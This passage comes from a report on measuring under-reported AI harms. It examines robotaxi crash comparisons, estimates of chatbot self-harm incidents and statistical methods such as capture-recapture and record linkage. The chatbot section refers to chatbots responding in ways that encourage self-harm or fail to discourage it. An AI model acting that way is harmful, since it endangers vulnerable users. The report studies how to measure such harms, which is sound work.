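The researchers' judgement of severity is subjective, and one of their checks on it is weaker than they suggest. The records mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes they marked "yes", 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the remaining 577. Teoh and colleagues take this as a sign that they may have counted too many crashes as reportable. But that 16% is about 92 crashes, which brings the total with police involvement to about 180, slightly more than the 159 they counted as reportable. Police may turn up at a minor robotaxi crash just because the car is blocking the road.

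This hardly threatens the main result. To match the human rate, Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 of the 308 crashes they left out. The injury comparison is less secure because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could have been hurt.

Other researchers instead correct the human figure by adding an estimate of the crashes that drivers never report. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), these make up around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Doubling the human rate gives about 8 crashes per million miles, a little above Waymo's unfiltered 7.4. But this assumes that unreported human crashes are as minor as the ones robotaxi companies have had to report, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car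 park.

IIHS's method works only where a company describes its crashes. Tesla withholds these descriptions for its robotaxis, so nobody outside the regulator could apply the method to them. The method also requires someone to read every report, which Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Chatbots present the opposite problem, since almost nobody reports incidents involving them. Mengesha and colleagues asked how often chatbots in the United States respond in ways that encourage self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or fail to discourage them. They used a language model to find matching incidents in the AI Incident Database and estimate the smallest and largest number of people each could have affected.

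It found two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Under the method's rules, a database with fewer than three matches in either year supports no conclusion, so these counts alone couldn't establish a trend. The estimated harm for 2025 nevertheless ranged from 10,014 to 110,025.

Nearly all of that range comes from two of the 12 entries, one about a statement by OpenAI on its users' conversations and the other about an assessment of chatbot personas. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the two, so OpenAI's statement could account for most of the range or little of it. The final digits of the two totals suggest that the other ten entries together added about 14 to 25 people. If OpenAI had not made its statement, or the assessment had not been published, the estimate could have been many times smaller without any change in what chatbots did.

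The same thing happens with other harms. The database had 21 matches in 2025 for investment scams that used deepfakes, and the estimated number of victims ranged from 23 to 970,166.

For their final answer on self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues used much larger estimates than the database could supply. They estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while exposure grew from 4 million to 12 million. Harm per unit of exposure therefore fell from 0.6 to 0.33, and they classified the trend as "mitigating", with medium confidence and a probability of 58.6%, even though the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds.

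The April draft reached the opposite conclusion. It classified chatbots and self-harm as "escalating", using matches from the OECD's monitor and an estimate that the number of Americans who turn to chatbots for emotional support had grown from 64 million to 88 million. The choice of exposure figure is enough to reverse the result. With the draft's slower exposure growth, the later version's harm figures would show harm per use rising by about a fifth.

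The evidence doesn't settle whether chatbots are becoming safer for people at risk. Public attention to the subject grew sharply in 2025, and a method that relies on stable reporting can't separate the effect of that attention from a change in the chatbots.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Researchers can sometimes estimate how likely an incident is to be reported. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count wild animals, does this by measuring how much two incomplete lists overlap.

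Suppose a city wants to know how many people its delivery robots injured last year. Hospitals recorded 60, an insurer recorded 50, and 20 people are on both lists. The hospitals therefore recorded 40% of the insurer's cases. If they recorded the same share of all cases, the total is 60 ÷ 0.4, or 150. The two lists contain 90 different people, so about 60 injured people are on neither.

Researchers have used the method for road deaths, a fairly close parallel. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* combined police and hospital records from Malawi and estimated 0.192 to 0.209 deaths per 1,000 people a year. The police records alone showed only 0.075, so the police had missed more than 60% of the deaths. The World Health Organization reached a similar estimate by a different method, which makes both more believable.

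The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't affect a case's chance of being on the other. Suppose the robots really injured 150 people, but serious injuries tend to lead to both a hospital visit and an insurance claim, so 40 people are on both lists instead of 20. The estimate drops to 75, half the true number. If instead the insurer mostly hears from people with bruises who never went to hospital, and only ten people are on both lists, the estimate rises to 300.

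The first kind of error is the more common one in work on violent deaths. HRDAG, a group that analyses human rights data, says in *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* that it has typically found that a killing on one list is more likely than average to be on others. Lum and Ball (2015) explain in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* that lists of homicides tend to favour well-known victims and killings in daylight, in cities and in front of witnesses. AI incidents that are dramatic and easy to understand are likewise more likely to appear on every list.

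This rules out the most obvious pair, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. Both rely on the news, so their overlap mainly reflects which stories got wide coverage. A researcher who applied capture-recapture to them would get a total that looked scientific but was far too low.

Medical device reports have a different flaw, because the manufacturer's list includes cases that hospitals sent it. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such cases "precaptured" and show that they can seriously bias the estimate, even in more complex models meant to account for links between lists.

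Capture-recapture estimates the total number of events from the overlap between two lists. If the lists are independent, it can correct for reporters who miss or ignore a large share of events. Splitting the cases by severity helps when serious cases are more likely to appear on both lists. But even then, the estimate leaves out harms that neither list's reporters could have noticed, such as those caused by a miscalibrated risk score.

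### Comparing shares of reports

Drug regulators often don't know how many people took a medicine, so they use disproportionality analysis, which doesn't require that number. It compares the share of one product's reports that mention a particular problem with the share among other products' reports.

Suppose a hospital monitoring program has 200 reports, and 20 of them (10%) concern missed alarms. Among similar programs, the share is 2%. The fivefold difference is a reason to look more closely at the alarms. This ratio doesn't depend on how many hospitals use the program or how diligently its maker reports problems. If the maker reported twice as many problems of every kind, 40 of 400 reports would concern missed alarms, which is still 10%.

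The method can therefore correct for unknown exposure and for differences between companies that affect all their reports equally. It fails when people become more likely to report one particular problem. After a newspaper story about missed alarms, for example, the share of reports about missed alarms would rise even if the program had not changed.

A company can also hide a problem this way without meaning to. Suppose the maker starts logging every customer's mistake, as Dario seems to have done with its glucose meter, and adds 800 harmless reports. Missed alarms fall from 20 of 200 reports (10%) to 20 of 1,000 (2%), and the warning disappears. Even a strong warning doesn't show how often a problem occurs, because one problem can make up an unusually large share of a product's reports when the product has very few other problems.

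### Linking reports to other records

Record linkage means matching entries about the same person or event in different databases. Researchers matched police, ambulance and hospital records from 2008 for one road in Pakistan and found 1,095 injured people. *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries* reports that police records included 10.6% of them, ambulance records 43.5% and hospital emergency department records 54.9%. The police recorded a larger share of the deaths, 22.6%.

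Linkage corrects several faults that counting can't. It removes duplicates and replaces the filer's account of the outcome with a medical one, which would reveal a death that a manufacturer had filed as a malfunction. It can also find harm that appears later and elsewhere, such as tumours that a clinic's software missed but a cancer registry recorded.

Insurance claims are useful because people file them to get money, regardless of what the company thinks of the event. Teoh and colleagues say their results are consistent with a study Waymo published of liability claims against its cars over 25.3 million miles. Claims also have gaps, since people often don't file them for small losses and insurers rarely share their data.

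Matching needs details that many AI reports lack, such as the date and place of the event. In the Pakistani study, matching nameless records on date, time, age or gender lowered the injury count by 73. NHTSA could link its crash reports much more reliably than outsiders can, because it holds the full vehicle numbers and exact dates that it removes from the public files.

Another limit would remain even with better data. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that matched reports of drug side effects to hospital records, lists as one of its conditions that both sources define a case the same way. But a hospital record of a stroke after surgery won't show that navigation software was wrong. Linkage can show that the patients of one product had more strokes, but someone still has to investigate the cause.

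### Looking for harm without waiting for a report

The cameras on Austin's school buses recorded cars that passed illegally, whether or not a driver, parent or company complained. This kind of active surveillance largely avoids the biases that come from who notices an event, who has an interest in reporting it and what is in the news.

The cheapest independent check is to review a random sample of cases. Suppose a hospital's AI reads 10,000 chest scans in a year and staff report 12 misreadings. Independent radiologists then re-read 1,000 of those scans, chosen at random, and find eight misreadings that nobody had reported. Each scan had a one in ten chance of being in the sample, so those eight represent about 80 unreported misreadings among all 10,000 scans, and the estimated total is 12 + 80, or 92. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives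 this formula for disease surveillance.

It is a form of capture-recapture in which the researchers create the second list themselves, so they know the two lists are independent. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample only after the ordinary reporting period has closed, so that it can't influence who files a report. The radiologists also should not know which scans staff had complained about.

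The estimate is rough because the sample contained only eight new errors. The real total could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 170, but even the low end is nearly four times the number staff reported.

Surveys can also help estimate unreported harms to people at home. The later version of Mengesha and colleagues' paper cites survey research in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a consumer organisation. At that rate, the roughly 73,000 complaints of investment fraud that the FBI received in 2025 would imply some 1.5 million victims. That estimate is probably too high, because the surveys date from 2005 to 2017 and people who lose their savings are more likely to complain than people who lose twenty dollars. A new survey of investment fraud would give a more accurate reporting rate, and including questions about AI could show how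 many victims knew that a video was fake.

Active surveillance finds only what its designers look for, and it can produce huge numbers of false alarms, as Amazon's loose matching of training data did. People therefore have to check samples of both what the software flags and what it passes.

Rare harms are the hardest to find this way. If software causes a serious injury once in every 10,000 scans, radiologists would have to re-read 10,000 scans, on average, to find one case. Regulators will still need reports to discover such injuries, and can then use linked records to count them.
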